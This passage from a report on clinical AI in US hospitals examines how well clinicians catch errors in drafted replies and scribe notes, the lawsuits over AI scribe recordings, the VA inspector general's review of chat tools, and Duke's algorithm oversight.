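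A hospital that tracked only how often clinicians accept drafts would not notice the difference between the first and last rows. Careful checkers catch 93 more errors a month, but even if they discarded all of those drafts, the number of drafts used would fall by less than 1%. By comparison, rewording the model's instructions in New York changed usage by eight percentage points. Better checking would also lower the acceptance rate, which would look like falling adoption.

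Satisfaction surveys have a similar weakness, because people who miss an error don't know to complain about it. In the simulation, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use, although all but one had sent at least one error. Patients can't be expected to catch more errors than physicians. In a survey experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, 1,455 members of a patient advisory group preferred AI-drafted replies to physician-written ones, however serious the medical problem. Physicians had checked those AI drafts, but a patient who liked a reply's tone would have had little way of knowing if nobody had checked it.

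### A portal chatbot with no clinician in between

UC San Diego Health has tried a tool that answers patients directly. A patient opens a test result in the portal, clicks "Virtual Assistant" and types a question, and GPT-4.1 replies in plain language. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a usability test of the tool in July and August 2025. Volunteers used a separate copy of the portal that contained their own records, and an IRB approved the study.

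Before the study, engineers audited the design, and quality managers tested whether it worked. The model's instructions told it to rely only on the test results provided, never to invent results, and to write at a sixth-grade reading level. Such instructions help but don't guarantee accuracy. ChatEHR's summaries, for example, averaged more than two unsupported claims despite a similar instruction.

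Of 211 people who consented, 131 completed the survey. They gave the chatbot 81 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. The volunteers had an average age of 60, and 82% had a college degree. Those without a degree were more eager to use it again, which is mildly encouraging because they may have more trouble understanding test results.

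The chatbot's error rate in the San Diego study is unknown, because the research team reviewed some answers at the start but did not log or systematically check later ones. In Boston, physicians watched AMIE's chats, which made it possible to put an upper bound on how often a chat needed stopping, but the San Diego study provides no such bound.

In one example from the paper by Tai-Seale and colleagues, a patient whose report described several colon polyps asked how worried to be. They comment that such a patient should hear that one polyp was benign, but also that its size made continued surveillance necessary. A patient told only that the polyp was benign might feel reassured and skip the next colonoscopy.

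Epic has developed automated testing to take the place of a clinician's check. Software simulates patients of different ages and literacy levels in thousands of conversations with the chatbot. Another model grades the answers for quality and safety, and people periodically audit the grader. Epic can repeat the tests after every change and include rare emergencies that 131 volunteers might never bring up. But the simulated patients may not ask what real ones do, and the paper reports neither the chatbot's error rate nor the grader's. Three of the paper's authors work for Epic.

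Epic cited the San Diego trial before the results were published, while promoting a coming feature that would let patients chat with AI about test results. It did so at its customer meeting in August 2025, the week the trial ended, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘This isn’t just hype’*. Several health systems now use Epic's chatbot, Emmie. At Sutter Health in California, Emmie can answer general health questions and summarize a patient's notes and results, but it cannot diagnose anyone or message the care team.

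The care team cannot read the chats either. Trevor Berceau, a research and development director at Epic, told TechTarget that this protects patients' privacy, since some prefer to ask a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms. That concern is reasonable, but without access to the chats, a patient's doctor will learn of a bad answer only if the patient mentions it. California's exemption for reviewed messages could not cover these chats, so patients there would get a disclosure and a way to reach a person instead of a clinician's review.

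Hospitals can still keep a clinician involved in explaining results. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, another Epic tool drafts a plain-language note about each result, and the clinician edits it before the patient sees it. Patients have to wait for the note, and the clinician may miss errors in it, but someone with medical training has had the chance to object to it.

### Making the check work better

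Reminding clinicians to be careful is unlikely to be enough. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that hospitals rely too much on clinicians' vigilance and should design tools to support it. Training may not be enough either. A newsletter by Patel describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI were still 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate when they saw wrong AI advice.

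Hospitals could measure how often their clinicians miss errors in drafts by repeating the simulation Biro and colleagues ran. They would add messages from invented patients to clinicians' inboxes, plant errors in some of the drafts, and count how many replies still contained the error. Because the patients are invented, no real patient would be at risk. If the miss rate is near two-thirds, about 85 planted errors would estimate it to within ten percentage points. A large clinic could collect that many over a few months without burdening anyone much. Clinicians would have to know that the tests happen, though not which messages are tests. Knowing this might keep them more alert, but Biro and colleagues did not test that.

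Another remedy is to highlight the parts of a draft that are most likely to be wrong. This works best for statements that software can compare with the record, such as a drug name or a lab value, and less well for omissions, because there is no text to highlight. A warning on the whole draft could cover both kinds of error. Chen and colleagues' error checker, which compares a draft with past replies to similar messages, gives some idea of how accurate such warnings might be. On 100 drafts that a physician also reviewed, it found 58% of the specific errors the physician had identified, and 56% of the errors it reported were ones the physician had not identified.

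Even a checker this limited could help. Suppose it flagged 58% of dangerous errors and clinicians fixed every one, but became so complacent about unflagged drafts that they missed 90% of the errors in them. They would miss 38% of all dangerous errors, compared with 67% in the simulation. The benefit would shrink if clinicians began to ignore the warnings because of false alarms.

It may be easier to change what the tool drafts. Mandal's team suggested drafting replies only to messages where a draft is likely to help, which would spare staff from reading many useless ones. A hospital could also turn off drafts for messages about new symptoms, so that clinicians would have to think about those messages themselves. Training can also lead models to ask more questions. The small models in the Dartmouth study asked about symptoms in 29% of drafts, up from 2%, after training aimed at the kinds of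 content clinicians include.

Hospitals would still need to audit the replies that patients receive, including those that clinicians heavily edited. A single reviewer is not enough. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians made 344 assessments of 243 replies, about half of them drafted by AI, and their agreement on whether a draft was usable was close to zero (0.012 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). At Mayo, clinicians agreed less about correctness than about empathy. An audit would probably work better with a narrower question, such as whether the patient needed to be seen that day and whether the reply made that clear. Two clinicians could answer it separately for each message, and a third could settle disagreements.

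## Software that records visits and writes the notes

An ambient scribe records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note from the recording. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, ranks scribes among the most quickly adopted AI tools in medicine. Unlike tools that summarize charts or draft replies, scribes have to record the patient, which is illegal in California and some other states unless everyone in the conversation agrees.

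### From conversation to signed note

A clinician using Abridge, one of the leading scribes, selects the appointment from a schedule, asks the patient for permission and starts recording. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript. A language model then picks out the medically relevant details and arranges them as a draft note. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and adds it to the patient's record.

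Errors can enter at each step. A microphone picks up only sound, so if the doctor looks at a rash without describing it aloud, the rash can't get into the draft. Transcription gets worse when the room is noisy or people talk over each other. Professional human transcribers get about 6% of words wrong, and *For the record* cites software that now does better, but an average doesn't show which words are wrong. One system changed the instructed time for wearing an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Systems often drop or mistranscribe "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question about allergies. Error rates were higher for Black patients than for white patients, and higher for non-native English speakers.

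The language model can invent content and omit things said during the visit. Studies in the same review found invented content in 1.47% of note sentences, and rated 44% of those sentences as serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At that rate, four 40-sentence notes would contain about one such sentence on average. The models omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and about a sixth of those omissions were equally serious.

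A clinician doing the final check of a scribe's draft has an advantage over one checking a chart summary because they were in the room for the visit, though this helps less at the end of a day with 20 patients. Abridge lets the clinician select a passage of the draft and see the transcript or play the audio behind it. This works well for checking a doubtful statement, but not for finding an omission.

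### What Yale's review board decided

Between February and October 2024, outpatient clinicians at six US health systems tried Abridge. They filled in a survey before they started and another after 30 days. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) report that Yale's IRB judged the analysis of these surveys not to be human subjects research. The health systems had collected the answers for quality improvement, and the analysts received them only in aggregated form, with identifying details removed.

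The ruling looks right under the Common Rule. The project had some features of research, since the team registered its statistical plan in advance and published the results for other hospitals to use. But the two analysts had no contact with the clinicians and no identifiable data about them, so the analysis involved no human subjects.

The IRB's ruling is also narrow, covering only the analysis of clinicians' survey answers. The patients whose visits Abridge recorded weren't subjects of that analysis. The IRB did not decide whether the notes were accurate, whether patients had really agreed to the recording, or how long to keep the audio. Those decisions belonged to the six health systems. A reader who sees an IRB mentioned in the paper could easily assume that a board had examined the scribe.

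A trial at UCLA got more review, although it recorded patients in much the same way. Its researchers randomly assigned physicians to use a scribe or write notes as usual. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that both the university's IRB and its Health AI Council approved the protocol. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registry entry, specifies that physicians had to tell patients about the recording and get their verbal consent, and that the researchers tracked refusals. As with the two versions of the summarizer project, the difference in review came from the study's design, not the risk to patients.

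### How much time scribes save

In the six-system survey, the proportion of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with Abridge. Clinicians also estimated that they spent 0.9 fewer hours a week on notes after clinic, or about 11 minutes less each workday.

There are several reasons to discount these figures. The study had no comparison group. Only 272 of the 451 clinicians who took part completed both surveys, and those who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to finish. The burnout result comes from just 186 people, partly because one health system didn't ask about burnout. Abridge sent out the surveys at five of the six systems, the answers were not anonymous, and each question in the second survey began with "With Abridge". An Abridge employee was also an author of the paper, although the two people who ran the statistics took no money from the company.

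The UCLA trial is stronger evidence. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports on 238 physicians in 14 specialties, divided among three groups for two months. One group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another a scribe called Nabla, and the third had no scribe. Software logs recorded how long each physician spent writing notes. The average fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds in the Nabla group, but it also fell by 18 seconds in the group without a scribe. The researchers estimated that Nabla reduced writing time by 9.5% relative to having no scribe (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX had no clear effect on time.

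These averages probably understate the effect on a note that a scribe drafted, because physicians used DAX in only about a third of their visits and Nabla in slightly fewer. The trial also found improvements in stress and exhaustion with both products, though some of the intervals for Nabla included zero. DAX seems to have relieved physicians at least as much as Nabla did, even though it saved them no measurable time. Physicians may have found editing a note less tiring than writing one. They also knew they had been given a scribe, and many had probably hoped for one, which could have affected their answers.

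The largest of the three studies followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, compared how adopters' and non-adopters' use of the record system changed over time. This method removes steady differences between the groups, such as adopters having always typed faster. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have (95% interval 9.1 to 17.7). According to Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, they spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (13.7 to 18.3). If both estimates are right, adopters spent a few of the minutes they saved on other tasks in the record, but the intervals are too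 wide to be sure.

Most clinicians at these institutions chose whether to adopt a scribe, so those who expected to benefit probably signed up first. Even so, the savings were only 3% of total record time and 10% of documentation time. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that the 32% of adopters who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved about three times as much documentation time. Time spent in the record outside working hours did not change significantly. This conflicts with the self-reported savings in the Abridge survey, but the logs are more trustworthy. Stanford's physicians also thought a tool had saved them far more time than their logs showed.

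Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author, said the time savings were too modest to fully explain the drop in burnout that earlier studies had found. The results for DAX at UCLA suggest the same. Buying a scribe to help exhausted doctors may still be sensible, but there is less reason to expect it to pay for itself through extra appointments. Adopters saw about one more patient every two weeks, which brought in $167 a month per clinician.

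### What the studies didn't measure

UCLA's was the only one of these three studies to cover errors in the notes. Physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns, and they reported one mild safety event. As with drafted replies, physicians could not report the errors they missed. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) notes that the five-institution study assessed neither the quality of the notes nor clinical outcomes. The Abridge survey did not cover patient outcomes either.

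Ekstrom found a similar pattern in six published evaluations of scribes in real use, one of which was the Abridge survey. A measure counted as systematic if it used a validated questionnaire, system logs or a structured audit. The counts come out as follows:

| What the evaluations measured | Systematically | Informally | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinician satisfaction or burnout | 5 | 0 | 1 |
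| Communication with patients | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Content of the notes | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Effects on clinicians' reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Differences by language or demographic group | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Ekstrom classified the six alone and chose them as illustrations, so the table does not cover all the research. If anything, it overstates how systematically efficiency was measured, because it counts the Abridge survey as a systematic measure even though the survey asked clinicians to estimate their own time. Hospitals may also have measured other things without publishing the results.

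At least one trial did assess the notes. Afshar and colleagues introduced a scribe to 66 practitioners in stages over 24 weeks, and their time on notes fell by about 22 minutes a day. Average scores for documentation quality ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5, according to Consultant360, a site for clinicians. These scores are only partly reassuring, because *For the record* found that scores of this kind tend to be higher for organization and readability than for accuracy and don't consistently track safety, so a well-organized note with the wrong dose could still score well. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* covers a separate study in which people wrote better notes than AI scribes did.

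A hospital could measure errors directly by having clinicians compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, but it would have to do so quickly. In the six-system study, patients were told that the audio and transcripts would be erased after a short grace period. Early deletion protects privacy but destroys the only complete record of what the patient said. A reasonable compromise would be to ask a few hundred patients for separate permission to keep their recordings until an auditor has checked the notes.

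### The lawsuits over recording

Patients have sued several health systems over Abridge. The accounts below come largely from the patients' side. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the recordings in the California cases were lawful.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in state court in late November 2025. He alleges that a Sharp clinic recorded his appointment that July without telling him, and that he found out only when he read his medical notes. The notes stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented, which he denies. The complaint alleges that Abridge, the software vendor, automatically inserted such statements into patients' charts, as de Marco reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. It also alleges that when Saucedo contacted Sharp,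 the clinic apologized, acknowledged the recording and told him the file might stay on Abridge's servers for about a month.

The suit seeks damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. Sharp said that privacy and patient safety were its "top priorities" but that it could not comment on pending litigation, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California's penal code allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so the total could exceed $500 million if a court found one violation for each patient. That is an extreme case, since many patients may have consented and no court has certified the estimate. But even one $5,000 award would equal about two and a half years of the extra revenue per clinician that a scribe brought in during the five-institution study.

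In April 2026, three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other California systems, in federal court. Two had visited Sutter and one MemorialCare. *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by their lawyers at Potter Handy, alleges that the patients did not receive "clear notice" that an AI platform would record their visits and send the audio outside the clinic. It relies on California's laws on recording, medical confidentiality and unfair competition, a common-law privacy claim and the federal Wiretap Act. The federal claim may be harder to win, because federal law generally allows recording if one party consents, and the doctor is a party. Hughes's report, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*, includes no response from either system.

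The words "clear notice" matter because a patient who signed a general privacy form at the front desk, or walked past a sign about AI, may have had some notice. The law firm Alston & Bird reads the complaint as arguing that general privacy notices, implied consent and offhand remarks by clinicians may not be enough, but notes that the complaint doesn't define what would be. If the case gets that far, a court may have to decide how much a patient must understand before consenting.

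Similar suits have followed in other states. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) covers one in Pennsylvania that involves Allegheny Health Network. In Ohio, a parent alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital recorded children's visits, including some for mental health care, and that Abridge used the conversations to improve its products. The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations (*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, 2026).

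A court in Washington State has ruled that patients don't have a right to the recordings, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The judge treated the audio as an administrative aid, like handwritten notes. If other courts agree, patients who think a note is wrong will often have no way to prove it, even while the hospital still has the audio.

### Consent on paper and in the exam room

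Staff from both Sutter and MemorialCare helped write the six-system Abridge study, which describes clinicians obtaining verbal consent before each recording. This doesn't contradict the lawsuit, which concerns later visits. A health system can also have a sound consent procedure that some clinicians forget to follow when they're running late. The study's results don't include how often clinicians asked for consent or how often patients refused, so they can't show whether the procedure worked even in 2024.

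Some evidence suggests that clinicians often don't ask patients for consent. *For the record* cites a survey in which only 59% of general practitioners said they routinely did so. Only 66% had read the product's terms and conditions, which clinicians need to do before they can tell patients where the recording goes.

What clinicians tell patients also affects whether they agree to a scribe. In another study from the same review, 81.6% of people agreed after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% agreed when the explanation covered data storage and the companies involved. Some patients said they would hold things back if a scribe was running. That could do real harm in mental health care. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that providers increasingly record these sessions. At UCLA, fewer than 10% of patients declined, perhaps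 because their own doctors asked them or because the doctors kept their explanations short.

UC San Diego Health, across town from Sharp, reportedly requires both written and spoken consent. A written form leaves a record and can explain storage, deletion and the vendor's role in more detail than a doctor has time for. Asking aloud lets the patient refuse on the day, when the visit may turn out to be about something more private than expected. But patients can easily forget a form they signed months earlier, and a busy clinician may forget to ask.

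Documentation alone doesn't show that a clinician notified the patient or reviewed the draft. At Stanford, each note that DAX drafts includes a section stating that the clinician did both, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. Nothing suggests that those statements are false. But if software fills in such a statement by default, a note can record that the patient was asked when no one did so, as Saucedo alleges happened at Sharp. A default statement that a clinician reviewed the draft could be wrong in the same way. A hospital that audited only its notes wouldn't detect either failure.

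Refusals are a better measure, and UCLA's trial shows that a hospital can track them. If 5% of patients would decline when asked, a clinician who asks 100 patients has only a 0.6% chance of hearing no refusals ($0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$). A clinician with hundreds of recordings and no refusals may be unusually persuasive, but more likely isn't asking, or is asking in a way that makes it hard to say no.

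Hospitals could also have clinicians ask for permission before recording and confirm it once the recording starts, so that the audio includes the patient's answer. Staff could check for that answer in a sample of visits before the audio is deleted. They could also send some patients a short message the next day asking whether anyone had told them about the recording. Some patients will have forgotten, so a few mismatches with the notes would prove little, but if half of a clinic's patients didn't know, the clinic would have a problem that no one could see from its consent policy alone.

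## Chat tools released without clinical review at the Veterans Health Administration

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the largest medical system in the United States, treats its ambient scribe as a tool that could affect patients' safety, so it tests and monitors it. But clinicians could also get a machine-written note by pasting a transcript of the visit into VA GPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, two general chat tools that had not gone through a comparable review.

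The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs VHA, began looking into the chat tools in October 2025. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short memorandum from January, warned of a potential risk to patients. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) gave the full findings in June. Neither document identifies a patient whom the tools harmed, but the inspectors were concerned that VA had no good way to find one.

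### How the tools reached clinicians

VA built VA GPT and gives all its staff Copilot Chat. It authorizes both for use with patient health information. A clinician pastes in text from a patient's record and adds a prompt, which is an instruction to the model. The clinician can then use the answer in a medical decision or copy it into the record.

Staff access to these tools grew quickly. VA's *Building the Future* (2025), the department's AI strategy, put wider access first among its five priorities. More than 100,000 employees had joined the VA GPT pilot, which cost $1.25 per user per month, and users estimated that it saved them two to three hours a week. Charles Worthington, VA's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee that every VA employee had access to a secure generative AI tool, according to FedScoop, a government technology news site.

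As with U-M GPT at Michigan, "secure" describes how the tool handles data, not how accurate its answers are. Federal policy also has separate processes for the security authorization of a system and the acceptance of risk from a particular use of AI.

VA's public list of its AI uses describes VA GPT as a tool for administrative tasks, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. But two small teams inside the department were encouraging clinical use. One was VHA's National AI Institute, which had three staff, and the other worked for the chief AI officer. They gave presentations on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for writing clinical documentation with VA GPT. VHA's guidance on appropriate clinical use of VA GPT was still a draft, and one VA AI leader told the inspectors that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

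VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasized the user's own responsibility. The comparison makes light review seem reasonable, since few hospitals would send a search engine to an AI committee, and a doctor who acts on a bad web page is responsible for that choice. The inspectors called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. A doctor who finds a dose on a website can judge the website, but a doctor with a machine-written visit note has to check it against the visit or the record, and may not know which sentence to doubt. At the time of the review, neither tool could search the web, so their medical knowledge was out of date. VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web.

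### Different ratings for similar work

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect human health and safety, among other things. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its users and provide human oversight. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.

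VA rated the scribe high-impact and did not give either chat tool that rating:

| | Ambient scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Drafts a note from a recorded visit | Answers any prompt, including requests for notes and summaries |
| VA's rating | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Testing for clinical work | Required before deployment | Not required |
| Monitoring of clinical output | Required | No central evaluation of prompts or output |
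| Number of users | About 4,000 | More than 95,000 for VA GPT alone |

The scribe figure comes from GovCIO Media's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*, and the VA GPT figure comes from MeriTalk. Many VA GPT users don't treat patients, so the difference in clinical use is smaller than the table shows. The inspectors found no way to measure how widely staff used the chat tools for clinical work.

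The inspectors found a sample of what staff asked the chat tools to do in an application that two VHA employees had created for colleagues to share prompts. The chief AI officer's team hosted the application on its discussion site. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes.

The clinical share of all use may differ from 59%, because people are more likely to save and share an elaborate prompt for a progress note than a request to shorten an email, and one shared prompt might serve a single clinician or hundreds. But the sample shows that staff were using the tools for the same kind of work as the scribe, and the evidence was on a site run by the team responsible for VA's AI.

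VA can make a case for its rating. OMB's definition covers only output that is a "principal basis" for a decision, and a clinician who checks a draft against the record may be relying mainly on the record. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) interprets the phrase similarly for hiring. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* argues that AI output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM adds that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use.

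This defense is flawed because it would also exempt the scribe, whose drafts clinicians check too, and because it assumes that the check works. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, which means many of them had not carried out the independent review that OPM describes.

VA seems to have rated each product as a whole. This works for a scribe because it has a single, clinical job. A chat tool is hard to place in a risk tier, as Stanford's chat window was, because it does whatever the user asks. OMB's memo lists repurposing AI for an unintended context as a source of risk, but an agency will miss that risk if it rates a product once, by its official purpose.

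OMB's reporting rules may make clinical uses of chat tools easier to miss. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a "specific scenario", but lets agencies report some common uses collectively, such as writing first drafts of documents and summarizing long reports, unless they are high-impact. A machine-written discharge summary could fit both descriptions, so it could be reported collectively unless someone notices that it concerns a patient.

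VA could instead rate note-writing and chart summaries as high-impact, whichever tool produces them, but not emails and meeting agendas. The inspectors suggested an organized effort to refine prompts and measure their error rates. This would be manageable, since the sample contained only 73 prompts for notes and summaries, and some of those probably overlapped. VA could test the best prompts on labeled records, as Stanford does with its automations, and give staff the versions that pass. Clinicians could still write their own prompts, but tested ones that were easy to find would probably replace many of them.

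The inspectors took similar care when they used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used standardized prompts that they had evaluated and colleagues had reviewed, then checked the output against the originals.

### An empty search of the incident system

VHA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that VHA shares with the Defense Department. It receives about 180,000 patient safety reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

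The system had no AI category. VHA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for one in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, its partner in running the system, had not formally decided. The center's AI lead explained that a patient safety manager may file an incident under what happened to the patient without identifying the role of a chat tool. For example, the manager might record a missed blood clot as a delayed diagnosis.

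For a chatbot's error to turn up in the search, someone has to notice it, report it, and write that AI was involved. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chat tools contributed to 200 harmful errors in a year, that staff noticed 30% of them, reported 10% of those they noticed, and mentioned AI in 10% of those reports. Each error would then have a 0.3% chance of appearing in the search. If the errors were independent, the probability of finding nothing would be

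$$(1 - 0.30 \times 0.10 \times 0.10)^{200} \approx 0.55$$

So even with 200 harmful errors, the search would find none more often than not. The real numbers could be much better or worse, and finding none does little to show which.

VHA's 180,000 reports don't make the result more reassuring, because they don't count observed uses of AI. Nobody knows how many clinical notes the chat tools helped write, and nobody was checking a known share of them. In Boston, a physician watched all 100 of AMIE's chats, so the absence of stops put an upper limit on how often the chats needed stopping.

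The search also found no mention of any other AI. According to MeriTalk, VA had 107 health and medical AI uses that were deployed or in pilots, including a tool that estimates patients' risk of overdose or suicide. At least one of them has very likely contributed to a near miss, so staff probably don't think to mention AI or don't know that it played a part. Some reports may also have named a product without calling it AI, and the search may have missed those, depending on the terms the inspectors used.

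VHA could not use patients' records to find where chat tools had been used either. Text that a clinician pastes from a chat tool looks like any other text, and VHA had no label for it. If a popular prompt turned out to leave out patients' allergies, VHA could not list the notes that needed correcting. VHA would need a way to trace those notes as well as an incident system with an AI flag, like Duke Health's, because the flag helps only once someone suspects that AI was involved.

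### Why officials put access first

VA warned in a July 2023 bulletin that generative AI could significantly harm veterans' privacy and safety. But VA leaders told the inspectors that they had prioritized rapid access over safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to minimize unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

This is close to federal policy. The 2025 memo directs agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation". It also tells them to let trained and accountable officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of AI. A nurse who pastes a chart into VA GPT is not accepting risk on the agency's behalf in that sense. The memo also calls for safeguards proportionate to the expected risk, so VA leaders could have tested the clinical prompts and still followed it.

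After the January memorandum, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that VA staff always make the decisions about care (*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, 2026). But OMB allows a tool to be rated high-impact whether or not a human oversees it, and clinicians can still base their decisions on a wrong summary.

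VA's patient safety experts might have raised these points earlier, but the AI teams did not coordinate with them when introducing the chat tools. The safety center's AI lead reported a single meeting about AI with VHA's Digital Health Office. Further attempts at contact did not lead to a joint working group. Involving the center would have been a practical safeguard, since it would have taken a few meetings.

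### Unapproved chatbots in other hospitals

Slow approval carries a risk too, because clinicians without an approved chatbot can open a public one and paste in a patient's details. There are few reliable figures on how often this happens. The best-known survey comes from Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells a clinical reference product and urges clinicians to use only purpose-built AI. In that survey, 17% of more than 500 health care workers admitted to using unauthorized AI at work, according to Healthcare Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026). The true share could be higher, since some people won't admit to breaking a rule.

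Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports a larger number from the same survey. The 57% includes people who had only encountered such tools, so a whole department could be counted because one colleague used them. The survey also found that 30% of administrators, but only 9% of providers, were actively involved in developing AI policy. A hospital that leaves clinicians out of policy development may ban tools without learning why clinicians want them.

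Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* covers a smaller survey by Black Book Market Research, in which 58% of 136 front-line staff said they had used general AI tools for work in the past month. Common tasks included drafting messages to patients and pulling together clinical information. Black Book presents this as unapproved or informal use, but its question covered tools that some employers provide, such as Copilot. A VA nurse with permission to use Copilot Chat could have answered yes.

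These surveys are too weak to show whether VA's early release kept many staff away from public chatbots, though it probably kept some away. That would be a real gain for privacy, but it would do less for accuracy, because a clinician who moves the same untested prompt from a public chatbot to VA GPT may get much the same errors. An approved tool does at least let a hospital study how staff use it, as Stanford did by sampling ChatEHR's conversations.

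### What VA has promised by April 2027

The inspectors did not ask VA to withdraw the chat tools. Their June report made three recommendations to the under secretary for health, who runs VHA:

- Review how staff use the tools, define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
- Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should be adapted for clinical use of the chat tools.
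- Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programs, and train staff to recognize and report AI-related events.

VHA agreed "in principle" with the first and fully with the other two, and set a target of April 2027 for all three, 15 months after the January warning. In the meantime, VHA gave the patient safety center a seat on its AI assessment subcommittee, and the center planned to work with the Defense Health Agency on adding an AI category to the incident system.

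A new working group will write the guidance. VHA's plan includes performance tests before deployment, continued monitoring, training for particular uses, and penalties for staff who use the tools inappropriately. The penalties could undermine the third recommendation, because a clinician who finds an error in a note from VA GPT is less likely to report it if the report could also be evidence of a violation. VHA could reduce this problem by promising not to punish staff for errors they report themselves, unless they were reckless.

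John Bartrum, the under secretary who signed the response in May, left in early July after less than seven months in the job, and VA named an acting replacement (Kime, 2026, *VA's top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named*). The office is still responsible for the commitments, so a successor will have to meet the deadline.

VA plans to expand the scribe gradually and was seeking a department-wide contract for it in 2026, according to *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026). The expansion should move some note-writing from the chat tools to a product that VA tests and monitors. It would do little for clinicians who use VA GPT to summarize old records, since a scribe works from the conversation between clinician and patient.

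## Duke Health's system for finding harm after launch

Staff at Duke Health, an academic health system in North Carolina, can mark a patient safety report as involving AI. The VA incident system that the inspectors searched does not have this option. Duke has also reviewed clinical algorithms through a single program since 2021, so a tool that harms a patient should already have people responsible for it and a plan for monitoring it.

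### Review in four phases

The program is called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care at Duke, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The rule also covers fixed formulas that doctors have agreed on and tools that follow published guidelines, so nobody can avoid registering a product by arguing that it isn't AI.

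Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, describe the program's four phases. The last column applies them to the chart summarizer, as an illustration:

| Phase | What happens | What it could mean for a summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Model development | The team tests the tool on past data | Clinicians check summaries of old hospital stays against the records |
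| Silent evaluation | The tool runs on live data, but clinical staff get no alerts | The tool drafts summaries that no treating doctor sees |
| Effectiveness evaluation | A small group uses the tool, and the team compares it with an existing standard | Doctors on one ward sign edited drafts, and the team compares these with handwritten summaries |
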